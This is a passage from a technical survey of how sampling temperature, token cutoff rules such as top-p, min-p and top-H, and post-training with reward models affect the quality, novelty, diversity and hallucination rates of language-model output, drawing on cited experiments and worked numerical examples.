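The researchers also used a top-k cutoff of 50 throughout, because text quality otherwise falls quickly at high temperatures. They therefore measured the small loss of coherence with a sampler that already excluded nearly all of the vocabulary at every step. Without the cutoff, the stories at temperature 2 would probably have been much worse.

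In a separate test, they generated 100 stories at each temperature and measured how similar each was in meaning to the story from greedy decoding. High-temperature stories were not much further from it than low-temperature ones. Raising the temperature made unusual stories turn up sooner in a small sample, but it didn't let the model reach a new region of stories.

Comparing stories with the model's own greedy output is a narrow test of novelty. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, compared outputs with the training data instead. They used OLMo-7B, a base model whose training data are public, and calculated originality as the share of n-grams in an output that never occur in those data. GPT-4o rated quality from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They then combined the two numbers with the harmonic mean:

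combined score = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

Padmakumar and colleagues call this score "novelty", although it includes quality. The model completed children's stories, wrote single lines of poetry on request, and solved practical problems with a given set of household objects. Each task had 250 prompts, and the model produced one output per prompt at each of five temperatures. The table gives quality, originality and the combined score, in that order, with originality measured on runs of five words.

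| Temperature | Stories | Poetry | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.743 / 0.298 / 0.403 | 0.237 / 0.355 / 0.130 | 0.409 / 0.502 / 0.394 |
| 0.75 | 0.786 / 0.321 / 0.437 | 0.368 / 0.352 / 0.176 | 0.454 / 0.509 / 0.435 |
| 1 | 0.766 / 0.374 / 0.477 | 0.394 / 0.413 / 0.258 | 0.458 / 0.520 / 0.434 |
| 1.5 | 0.564 / 0.478 / 0.459 | 0.358 / 0.493 / 0.330 | 0.373 / 0.601 / 0.416 |
| 2 | 0.284 / 0.549 / 0.302 | 0.307 / 0.547 / 0.327 | 0.287 / 0.697 / 0.370 |

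As temperature increases, the combined score rises and then falls on all three tasks. It peaks at a temperature of 1 for stories and 1.5 for poetry. For tool use, the highest scores, at 0.75 and 1, are nearly equal.

More surprisingly, the top half of the table shows that quality and originality both rose on every task as the temperature went from 0.5 to 1, so 0.5 was a bad setting rather than one side of a tradeoff. The tradeoff begins at about 1. From there to 2, the stories lost nearly two thirds of their quality while their originality rose by about half. Poetry lost much less quality, perhaps because a single line gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake than a whole story.

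These numbers come from one fairly small base model, and the automatic quality ratings are rough. Human scores for samples of the same kinds of output had a correlation of only 0.53 to 0.62 with the automatic scores. With only one output per prompt, the experiment also couldn't measure diversity.

### How the score picks the best temperature

The best temperature in such a study depends on how the researchers combine novelty and quality. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, multiply them:

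creativity = novelty × quality

They credit this formula to Padmakumar and colleagues, who actually used the harmonic mean, a different formula that also gives a low score to an output that does badly on either measure.

Imagine a sampler with three settings:

| Setting | Novelty | Quality | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
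| High | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The medium setting is best on both scores. But if the user requires a quality of at least 0.8, only the low setting is acceptable, which limits novelty to 0.2. If the user cubes quality before multiplying, to give it more weight, the low setting is again best, with about 0.15 against 0.11 for the medium one. If the user cubes novelty instead, the high setting is best. The sampler is the same in every case, so a claim that some temperature is "best for creativity" includes a judgement about how much quality is worth. For someone who has to rely on each output, a minimum quality will often be more suitable than the product of quality and novelty.

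Multiplying novelty by quality gives a result that is easy to check, because the product rises only if novelty grows by a larger factor than quality shrinks. Wang and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 237 creative prompts at their usual temperature, 1.5 times that and twice that. They measured novelty as the share of four-word runs absent from a large text collection. Compared with the usual temperature, novelty was 11% higher and quality 15% lower at 1.5 times, and novelty was 36% higher and quality 56% lower at twice. Multiplying the averages gives 0.226 at the usual temperature, 0.212 at 1.5 times and 0.135 at twice, so the usual temperature scored best of the three on this formula.

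The harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller of the two numbers. In the sweep of OLMo-7B, few four-word runs were new to the training data, so low originality held the score down, and the score kept improving up to higher temperatures. Switching to four-word runs, with the same stories and poems, moved the best temperature for stories from 1 to 1.5. For poetry, the score was still rising at 2, the end of the range.

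The combined score also depends on whether one combines the measures before or after averaging. At temperature 1, the poetry had an average quality of 0.394 and an average originality of 0.413. The harmonic mean of those averages is 0.40, but Padmakumar and colleagues calculated the score for each line first and got an average of 0.258. An output that scores zero on either measure gets a combined score of zero. The gap shows that many lines did well on only one measure. Scoring each output first is better because nobody can use the originality of one line and the quality of another.

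### Why accuracy barely moves between 0 and 1

*The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze, 2024) tested nine models on multiple-choice exam questions, using five prompting techniques and temperatures from 0 to 1.6. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had no statistically significant effect on accuracy for any model, prompting technique or subject. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) objects that none of the models did extended reasoning, in which a model works at length before answering, and that averaging over the prompting techniques may have hidden differences between those techniques.

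Experiments on newer models mostly agree with Renze. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compares temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 recall questions, using four open models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports stable average accuracy at three temperatures for each of three models, on trivia, school mathematics and a broad test of knowledge.

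A larger study found a small advantage for a temperature of zero. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) covers 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Zero gave the best accuracy in 60% of them. If temperature made no difference, each value should be best about 25% of the time, so the advantage is probably real. With documents of 32,000 tokens, the median gap between the best and worst temperature was about two percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst model was more than 70 points.

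Temperature does affect the success rates of some models. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on engineering tasks at twelve temperatures from 0 to 1. The success rate of ministral-3 fell from 54% to 42% as the temperature rose. Two Gemma 4 models hardly changed, and gpt-oss:20b did better at higher temperatures when it reasoned longer.

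Accuracy can fall sharply at temperatures above 1. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) compares temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3 without any cutoff rule. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, Llama-3.1's accuracy fell by 38 percentage points at the higher temperature in the main experiment and by 45 in a separate run. Some of such a drop can come from outputs too garbled for the grading software to find an answer in, so the researchers count those outputs separately.

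Differences in the temperatures tested therefore explain much of the apparent disagreement. Lowering the temperature below 1 makes a token that is already much more likely than the others even more likely, so the output changes little. Raising it above 1 shifts probability into the long tail of bad tokens. Renze's null result covers only the safe half of the range that Peeperkorn and colleagues and Padmakumar and colleagues tested.

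The measured effect of temperature also depends on the task. On a multiple-choice question, a model can phrase its working in many ways and still reach the right letter. A story can take a new direction or become incoherent at any of hundreds of tokens, and readers notice both. A measure that ignores wording will miss most of what temperature does.

The averages are also flat because questions respond differently to temperature. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) examined individual questions in programming, mathematics and puzzles about what people believe. They tested four models at 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each temperature. On nearly every question, the model either was always right at temperature 0 and did worse as the temperature rose, or was always wrong at 0, improved up to some temperature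 and then declined.

There is no third possibility at 0, because greedy decoding always gives the same answer, which is either right or wrong.

For example, take two questions, one that the model always gets right at temperature 0 and one that it always gets wrong. At temperature 1 it gets them right 70% and 30% of the time. Its average accuracy is 50% at both temperatures, and a study like Renze's would report no effect. But its reliability has collapsed. On the consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use for agents, the model scores 1 at temperature 0 and only 0.16 at temperature 1. Both questions are now a gamble. (Somebody who can check several attempts might still prefer the gamble.)

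A stable average is therefore weak evidence that temperature is harmless. Large changes on individual questions can cancel out in the average, and only repeated sampling of each question can detect them. No single temperature is right for a mixed set of questions. Orly and colleagues also found that the range of temperatures that works is narrower for hard questions than for easy ones, though it shrinks slowly as difficulty grows.

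### Lower temperatures don't remove false answers

Recent evidence gives little support to the common advice to set the temperature to zero to prevent hallucinations. *HalluHard* (2026), a set of difficult multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, found that temperature had a negligible effect on hallucination rates. In the document study, a temperature of zero increased hallucinations for most of the models, though it slightly improved overall accuracy.

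*Grounded Optimization* (2026) used its own detector to count unsupported statements in personal documents rewritten by GPT-4.1-nano. The average fell from 2.48 per document at temperature 0 to 1.80 at temperature 1. The counts imply only 25 documents per setting, and the standard deviation was larger than the average at every temperature, so the fall could easily be chance, as the researchers warn. With the full set of safeguards, the average instead rose from 0.12 to 0.24, a difference of three statements in total.

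In a contrary case, *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of molecules became less factually consistent as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Temperature may have mattered more here because a free description leaves more room for variation than an answer to a question does.

A temperature of zero doesn't help much because the model's most probable answer is often false. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines false answers that a Mistral and a Qwen model gave with high confidence, sampling ten new answers to each question. At temperatures up to 0.5, more than 82% of the new answers repeated the same false name or fact. At 0.7 the figure was 68% for Mistral and 72% for Qwen, and the correct answer appeared less than 7.1% of the time. At temperature 1, incoherent text, rather than the correct answer, replaced some of the false answers. Some of this persistence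 follows from choosing confident errors, and less confident ones would presumably vary more.

This fits the birthday example from the proofs, in which lowering the temperature almost eliminated false birthdays. There, the model wrote without a prompt, so a lower temperature made it write mostly about people whose birthdays it had learned. A model asked for a birthday it hasn't learned can't switch to another person. At temperature 0 it will give the same wrong date every time, unless its most probable response is "I don't know".

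The same thing limits diversity in tasks where no answer is false. In *The Paradox of Stochasticity*, Evstafev (2025) asked three small models to invent people at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. Across 889 records, 68% of the first names were John or Jane, and these two names dominated at every temperature. He also reports that rare names clustered between temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7, and takes this as a sign that moderate randomness is the most creative. The evidence for this is weak, because five of the eleven temperatures lie in that range and only 26 first names were rare.

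### What providers allow and recommend

Users can't run these experiments on some leading models. *HalluHard* tested GPT models, including GPT-5, at OpenAI's default temperature because the setting couldn't be changed. The paper also quotes Google's guidance for Gemini 3, which strongly recommends keeping the default of 1 because lower values can cause looping or worse performance, especially on complex mathematics and reasoning.

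That advice agrees with some of the evidence, though it is the opposite of "use zero for accuracy". Llama 2 and OLMo-7B didn't work through problems at length before answering, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens first. If it always picks the most probable next token, it may repeat itself, much as the older models did under beam search. The study of mechanics tasks similarly uses temperature 0 for ordinary models and the default, usually around 1, for reasoning models.

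Recommended sampling settings vary by model. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* followed the developers' advice for each model it tested, using a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95 for one and a temperature of 1 with no cutoff for another. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* reports that the recommended temperatures for the Gemma 4 models go above 1 for tasks that need more creativity. The same temperature can have different effects on different models, because post-training may have made a model's distribution very sharp or left it quite flat.

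The restrictions also bias the evidence. Nearly all the detailed sweeps use open models, many with 20 billion parameters or fewer, because outsiders can control them. Outside the companies that run the strongest closed models, little is known about how those models would behave at a temperature of 1.5.

### What a sweep can't show

A temperature sweep traces one curve of quality against novelty, for one model, one prompt and one set of other sampling settings. It can show where quality starts to fall and how much novelty the user gains in exchange. If the curve slopes downwards, changing the temperature alone can't raise both quality and novelty, but changing the model, the prompt or another sampling setting might.

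Temperature is a very limited tool because it never changes the order of the tokens. A token that the model ranks 50th is never more probable than the 49 above it, so its probability can't exceed 2% at any temperature. A better sampler for a given task might need to give that token 20%, which no temperature can do.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) includes a test of whether changing the temperature alone can make models produce outputs in the proportions of a target distribution. The researchers tried seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 on 36 prompts and compared the results with those of the same models fine-tuned for the task. Even with the best temperature for each prompt, chosen after seeing the results, the original models didn't match the fine-tuned ones. At a temperature of 3, no more than 30% of any original model's outputs were valid,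 and at 5 almost none were. One small model, Qwen3-0.6B, came close to the fine-tuned result at 0.5, but at most 9.5% of its outputs were valid at any temperature, so that result is based on very few outputs.

Padmakumar and colleagues also found at least one point on a better tradeoff curve. They gave the poetry task to OLMo-7B-Instruct, a post-trained version of their base model, at a temperature of 1. It scored 0.617 for quality and 0.705 for originality. The base model's best scores were 0.394 and 0.547, which it reached at different temperatures.

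## Experiments on rules that cut off unlikely tokens

If a cutoff rule removed every bad token and no good ones, users could raise the temperature as far as they liked without getting more errors. Researchers have proposed many cutoff rules since 2019, but the evidence is weak for their frequent claim that the newest one gives more diversity with little loss of quality. Recent experiments on which tokens are in the tail of the distribution help explain why.

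### The early rules

Holtzman and colleagues developed top-p to avoid both the repetition found in the most probable text and the nonsense that comes from sampling the whole vocabulary. They also noticed that the probability a model gives to each word of human writing keeps rising and falling, whereas in the output of beam search it stays high. A good sampler therefore has to pick less probable words some of the time while avoiding the very improbable ones.

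*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* was an early comparison of sampling methods across the full range of tradeoffs between quality and diversity, rather than at one setting each. Top-p did best when quality was the priority, but the methods performed about equally when diversity mattered most.

### Min-p

Top-p lets through much of the tail at high temperatures, as the worked example showed. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed a rule called min-p to fix this. It keeps token i if

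pᵢ ≥ p_base × p_max

Here p_max is the probability of the most probable token, and p_base is a number the user chooses, usually 0.05 or 0.1. Suppose the five most probable tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three. Min-p at 0.1 has a threshold of 8%, so it keeps only the first. If the most probable token had only a 12% probability, the threshold would fall to 1.2%, and min-p would keep many more tokens.

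The rule is easier to understand in terms of scores. A token that scores d points below the leader has exp(−d/T) times the leader's probability, so min-p keeps it if

d ≤ T × ln(1 / p_base)

With p_base at 0.1, min-p keeps tokens within 2.3 points of the leader at temperature 1 and within about 3.5 points at 1.5. In the worked example, the good alternatives are 2 points behind the leader and the bad tokens are 10 points behind, so min-p keeps exactly the four good tokens at both temperatures. It would admit the bad tokens only above a temperature of about 4.3. Unlike top-p, min-p isn't affected by how many bad tokens there are. But at temperature 0.5 the limit is only 1.15 points, so min-p removes the three good alternatives.

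Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improved both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. At temperature 2, Mistral 7B scored 26% with min-p and 6% with top-p on GPQA, a hard multiple-choice science test. Random guessing would score 25% because each question has four options, so much of min-p's advantage may just be that the model still gave readable answers.

### Why each rule needs its own temperature

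The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show how much temperature affects a comparison of these rules. The table gives the accuracy of Mistral 7B at several temperatures, starting with the best temperature the researchers found for each rule at its usual settings.

| Rule | Best temperature | 0.7 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 40.0% (at 0.1) | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
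| Min-p | 40.3% (at 0.2) | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

At a temperature of 1.5, min-p gets about 27 times as many answers right as top-p. With each rule at its best temperature, the difference is 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Both results are correct, but the first shows that min-p does less badly at a temperature that suits neither rule. Someone who wanted correct answers would not sample at 1.5, where min-p gets 18% right, because either rule gets about 40% right at its best temperature.

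Tuning for accuracy alone isn't enough, because someone might accept lower accuracy in return for diversity. Suppose one rule gives stories a quality of 6 and a diversity of 8, and another gives a quality of 8 and a diversity of 5. These numbers don't show which rule is better. To find out, an experimenter has to lower the temperature used with the first rule until its quality is also 8, and then compare the diversity.

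Nguyen and colleagues plotted accuracy against diversity on the mathematics problems, using 20 settings for each rule, and min-p was closer to the frontier. This is better evidence for min-p than the results at fixed temperatures, but it covers only one model. It also measures diversity by how much the texts of correct answers differ, and such variation matters less for arithmetic than for fiction.

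### The dispute over min-p

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence for min-p and concluded that it didn't support the claims. They ran GSM8K on models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from four families, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p. They compared the best score for each rule after the same number of tuning attempts. Min-p matched the other rules or did slightly worse. When they repeated the experiment with a different prompt format, min-p scored higher on two of 12 models.

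This sweep shows that min-p doesn't make models better at mathematics. It is less informative about diversity, because many of the models did best at low temperatures, where every rule keeps nearly the same few tokens and so should score about the same.

In the original study, 54 people rated stories by Llama 3 70B from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper had left out a third of the scores, those for plain sampling with no cutoff, and had pooled all the settings into a single statistical test. One group of settings used top-p at 0.1, which always picks the most likely token when its probability is at least 10%. The three stories this produced were nearly the same, and their average diversity ratings of about 2 pulled down top-p's overall average.

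The reanalysis excluded that group and compared min-p with each rival on quality and diversity at three temperatures, for a total of 12 tests. Min-p was significantly better in five of them. After a standard correction for the risk of chance findings across many tests, only min-p's quality advantage over plain sampling at temperature 3 remained significant. In their written comments, more participants favored plain sampling than favored min-p.

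Both analyses use data in which all participants read the same three stories for each setting, a weakness Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Fifty-four ratings measure the diversity of those three stories fairly well, but three other stories from the same sampler might have been much more or less alike.

Nguyen and colleagues answered some of the criticism in a revised version of their paper. They added the missing scores and withdrew a claim, based on a search with many false positives, that over 54,000 software repositories used min-p. They defended comparisons at fixed temperatures by arguing that users often pick one temperature and keep it. They also found that the software in their human study had applied the temperature after the cutoff. The cutoff had therefore chosen tokens as if the temperature were 1, and the temperature had only flattened the probabilities of the remaining tokens.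 This helps explain why stories from top-p at temperature 3 still scored 7.1 out of 10 for quality, although the same temperature cut a similar model's accuracy on GSM8K from 93% to almost zero.

They ran a second human study with the temperature applied first, and reported that it reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues read the new data differently. Min-p beat the other methods in some conditions at temperatures of 2 and 3, but its own quality and diversity ratings in those conditions were lower than at lower temperatures, so a user would get better and more varied stories by lowering the temperature.

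Min-p makes high temperatures much less harmful, which helps anyone who can't tune the temperature for each task. The evidence that it gives a better combination of quality and diversity than a well-tuned alternative comes mainly from the plot for mathematics problems. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that all the rules perform about equally after equal tuning, but say this needs more research.

### Limiting the entropy

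Min-p looks only at the leading token. Two distributions can have the same leader at 30%, one with two strong alternatives and the other with hundreds of weak ones, and min-p will use the same threshold for both. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025), in *Top-H Decoding*, use the entropy of the whole distribution instead. Their rule, top-H, looks for the set of tokens that holds the most probability while satisfying

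H(q) ≤ α × H(p)

Here p is the model's distribution, q is the distribution over the kept tokens after rescaling, H is the entropy, and α is a number between 0 and 1, which Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues set at 0.4. When the model spreads probability over many tokens, H(p) is high and the rule can keep more of them. The researchers proved that finding the best set is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known for every case. Top-H therefore approximates the best set by adding tokens from most to least probable and stopping just before H(q) would exceed the limit.

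In the worked example at temperature 1, the full distribution has an entropy of 1.24, so the limit is 0.50. The most likely token and one alternative have an entropy of 0.37. Adding another alternative would raise it to 0.67, so top-H stops at two tokens and loses two good ones. At temperature 1.5, the limit rises to 1.69, and top-H keeps all four good tokens and 111 bad ones, which together have a 7% chance of selection. The bad tokens contribute most of the entropy in the full distribution, so a large tail raises the limit meant to exclude it. Real tails fall away more gradually than the one in the example, so the problem may be smaller in practice.

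Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that top-H beat min-p by up to 25.63% on creative-writing benchmarks judged by another language model. When they raised the temperature of Llama-3.1-8B from 1 to 2, the win rate fell by 34.06% with top-p and by only 3.78% with top-H. But they ran min-p only at 0.1 and top-p only at 0.9, so the objection to the original min-p results applies here too. Win rates also measure the quality of individual texts rather than the diversity among them. The results still suggest that top-H tolerates high temperatures well.

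### How good tokens get lost in the tail

All these rules rank the tokens by probability and differ only in where they cut the list, so none can keep a good token that the model ranks low without also keeping every bad token above it. This may matter because human writers sometimes choose low-ranked tokens. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement across five models in which 8% to 18% of the tokens that human writers chose lay outside the usual cutoffs. If these cases were independent, even the lower figure would mean that such a sampler could reproduce only 19% of 20-token human passages word for word. It could still produce other good passages, so this figure doesn't measure how much the cutoffs reduce quality or diversity.

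Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied that drawback directly, applying the measures of validity and diversity from the frontier example to whole outputs. A diversity of 1 means that every valid output is equally likely. They describe two properties that a model would need to score well on both measures.

- **Order calibration** means that every valid next token is at least as probable as every invalid one. A token is valid if at least one valid output can follow from it.
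- **Shape calibration** means that each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid outputs that begin with it. If a model had to name a random US state and "New" were one token, "New" should have a probability of 8%, because four of the 50 states start with it, while "Ohio" should have 2%.

Here, "calibration" means that a model gives every valid output an equal chance, whereas in the proofs about hallucination it meant that the model's probabilities matched how often things occurred in the source.

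Testing order calibration requires knowing which tokens are valid, but nobody can list every valid story. The researchers therefore forced the model to use a given token, let it complete the text by greedy decoding, and had a second model judge the result. They counted the token as valid if the judge scored the text at least 9 out of 10 for grammar, meaning and overall quality.

In one test, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had begun a story with "In". The next token ranked 201st led to "In Obsidian City, the streetlamps were made of captured starlight", which scored 10. The token ranked 208th led to "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which scored 7. "Darth", ranked 35,007th, led to a story about a small droid in Darth Vader's castle, which also scored 10. A cutoff low enough to include "Darth" would also include tens of thousands of other tokens, many of them bad.

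The researchers measured this problem using precision, the share of kept tokens that are valid, and recall, the share of valid continuations that remain reachable. On a story task, they moved the cutoff from the first token down to rank 80,000. Precision fell steeply near the start, while recall kept rising slowly even far down the ranking. When they chose the best possible cutoff separately at each point over three consecutive steps, the tradeoff remained and worsened from each step to the next.

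Larger models did only slightly better across nine sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. With precision fixed at 0.8, recall stayed low and didn't rise steadily with size.

### Filtering by validity instead of rank

To see how much diversity cutoffs remove in practice, Banayeeanzade and colleagues built a sampler that chose the first two tokens of each output only from tokens they had already labelled valid, then generated the rest normally. For the ordinary rules, they tried a range of temperatures and cutoff settings and reported the highest diversity with a validity of at least 0.8. This avoids the main fault of the min-p and top-H comparisons. Higher embedding diversity and lower Self-BLEU both mean more varied outputs.

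| Method | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Validity filter, first two tokens | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No cutoff | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The filter gave the most varied outputs even though it controlled only two tokens, so the good tokens that cutoffs remove lead to different texts. Top-k, the oldest and crudest of the rules, came second. The ranking among the ordinary rules is uncertain because the researchers tried only six settings for top-k and four for min-p, which didn't include the popular 0.05. The gap in embedding diversity between the filter and top-k is also modest, at 0.07 compared with reported spreads of 0.11 to 0.15.

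Besides knowing which tokens were valid, the filter chose among them with equal probability, whereas the ordinary rules kept the model's uneven probabilities. Some of its lead may come from that difference. The other methods also had to reach a validity of 0.8, but the paper doesn't state that the filter's finished texts met the same requirement. The filter isn't practical, because labelling the tokens takes a huge number of test completions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues use it to argue that better samplers will need some signal of validity other than rank.

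### Why small losses become large

Two theorems show how losses at single steps build up over a long output. The theorem about cutoffs starts from the fact that precision and recall for a whole output are the products of their values at each step. Call a step hard if keeping the precision loss −ln(precision) at or below η forces the recall loss −ln(recall) to be at least ρ. If an output has at least m hard steps and its validity is at least 1 − δ, then

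recall ≤ exp(−ρ × (m − ln(1 / (1 − δ)) / η))

whenever the inner bracket is positive. In words, high validity leaves room for mistakes at only a few steps, and every other hard step has to throw away a fixed share of the valid continuations.

For example, suppose that at each of 20 steps, any cutoff with at least 99% precision removes half of the valid continuations. If 95% of whole outputs must be valid, precision can fall below 99% at no more than five steps. Each of the other 15 or more steps then halves the number of valid outputs the model can reach, leaving at most about one in 30,000.

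The theorem assumes that the sampler chooses among the kept tokens with equal probability. Real samplers choose probable tokens more often, so a bad token at rank 500 does much less harm than the theorem implies. But for the same reason, a good token at rank 500 adds little diversity, which is a failure of shape calibration.

The theorem about temperature deals with shape. It assumes that the valid tokens rank first at every step, so order is perfect, and that there is no cutoff. It also assumes that probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next, and that the number of valid tokens depends only on the position in the output. If m steps offer at least two valid tokens and validity is at least 1 − ε, then

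diversity ≤ exp(−m × c(ε))

where c(ε) is positive and approaches ln 2 as ε approaches zero.

Suppose that ten steps each offer two valid tokens. If the probabilities fall by a factor of q at each rank, the invalid tokens together have a probability of q². For this to be at most 1%, q can't exceed 0.1, so the better-ranked valid token must be at least ten times as probable as the other. Their split is then 91% to 9%, which is worth only 1.36 equal options out of 2, or 68% of the possible diversity. Over ten steps, 0.68 to the tenth power is about 2%. The same calculation for other levels of validity gives:

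| Validity of the whole output | Most diversity possible after ten steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 24% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Approaching 100% | 0.1% |

The last figure is 1 divided by 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. At that point, the model practically always gives the same output.

A cutoff would avoid this loss entirely, as in the worked example, because the theorem assumes that all the valid tokens come first. The theorem about cutoffs covers the case where they don't. Both problems arise in a real sampler, because high temperatures are safe only with a cutoff, which works only if good tokens are near the top.

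### US states and random digits

The researchers tested these ideas on tasks for which they knew every valid answer, such as naming a random US state or writing a string of random digits, so they could calculate validity and diversity exactly. On the digit task, changing only the temperature produced a clear tradeoff between the two, which got steeper as the strings grew from two digits to four.

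They also tried an ideal cutoff that was given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones they were. If ten were valid, it kept the top ten. On US states, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a validity of 1 and a diversity of 1 with this cutoff. The model therefore ranked every valid token above every invalid one, and top-k, top-p and min-p fell short only because they kept the wrong number of tokens. The right number changes from step to step because "New" can continue in four ways and "Rhode" in only one.

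On random digits, the same cutoff didn't immediately reach high diversity with that model. Even when the right number of tokens is known, an invalid token can rank above one of the digits, so keeping ten tokens includes the invalid token and drops a digit. In tests of four model families, though, the ideal cutoff often came close to a perfect result on plain digits.

It fell short more clearly when the digits also had to satisfy a condition on their sum. For example, if three digits may add up to at most 20 and the first two are 9 and 8, the last must be 0, 1, 2 or 3. To rank those four above the other digits, the model has to do the arithmetic while also producing random digits. Stories may be more like this task than like a list of states, because what can come next depends on everything that has already happened.

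### How far the results reach

The evidence that order calibration fails in open-ended writing depends on the judge, which agreed with human labels on 81% of 100 texts. Even if a model ranked every good token first, a judge that mislabelled a fifth of them would make good and bad tokens look mixed, which is the pattern the researchers were looking for. The pass mark was also so strict that a story beginning "Inedible, the clock on the wall began to tick backwards" counted as invalid with a score of 8, though many readers would accept it. The tasks with known answers avoid this problem, but they are much simpler than writing a story.

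Greedy completion produces only one text per token, so it could also mislabel a token as bad when most of its completions would be good. Banayeeanzade and colleagues checked this by sampling ten completions per token instead, and the results barely changed.

The experiments covered only short stretches of text. The tests of consecutive steps covered three tokens and tried 100 candidates at each step, taking every tenth token from the 1,000 most likely. The claim that diversity collapses over long outputs therefore depends on the theorems, whose assumptions are only roughly true. Real distributions fall steeply at first, as the theorem about temperature assumes, but their tails are much heavier than it assumes.

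A small share of the possible diversity can still amount to many different outputs. For example, there are ten billion possible strings of ten random digits. If every valid token ranks above every invalid one and validity is 99%, the theorem about temperature limits diversity to about 0.3% of the maximum, which is equivalent to about 32 million equally likely strings. The loss matters more when there are few valid answers, as with US states, or when the remaining outputs resemble one another, which this measure doesn't detect.

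## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

Cutoff rules act on the model's probabilities, which post-training changes. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a base model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning then trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The resulting model is usually far more useful than the base model, but it also tends to repeat itself across attempts at the same prompt.

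### How reward concentrates probability

If training only maximised the average reward, the model would do best by always giving the single answer with the highest reward. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes how this objective gradually concentrates probability on a few responses, even when many others would earn about as much. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model:

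average reward − β × D(π‖π₀)

Here π is the new model's distribution over answers to a prompt, π₀ is the earlier model's, D is the relative entropy between them, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximises this expression is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

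For example, suppose a user asks for a summer trip idea. Before post-training, the model suggests Yellowstone, Maine and Santa Fe 20% of the time each, and gives a useless answer the other 40%. The three suggestions are equally good, but raters slightly favor the more familiar ones, so they get rewards of 8, 7.5 and 7 respectively, while useless answers get 2.

| Training | Yellowstone | Maine | Santa Fe | Useless |
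|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| β = 1 | 50.5% | 30.6% | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training with β = 1 gives a very good tradeoff, because it nearly eliminates useless answers while all three trips still appear. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.1 removes the last 0.3% of useless answers, but also nearly all of the variety.

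The collapse depends on half-point differences in reward between equally good answers. Raters' taste is one source of these differences. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had people compare short poems. The raters' overall preference correlated at 0.34 with how pleasant a poem was and at −0.08 with how original it was. Raters with this taste would do little to reward originality, though pleasantness isn't quite the same as familiarity.

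Reward models also introduce errors. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts. Reward models agreed less with the human ratings when the responses were of similar quality. If a reward model scores two equally good answers differently, training can make the generative model favor the higher-scoring one.

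### The same model before and after

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an early comparison by Kirk and colleagues (2023), who trained models of 7 billion parameters to summarise text, some with supervised fine-tuning and some with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made the summaries less diverse, both in wording and on a measure based on a neural network.

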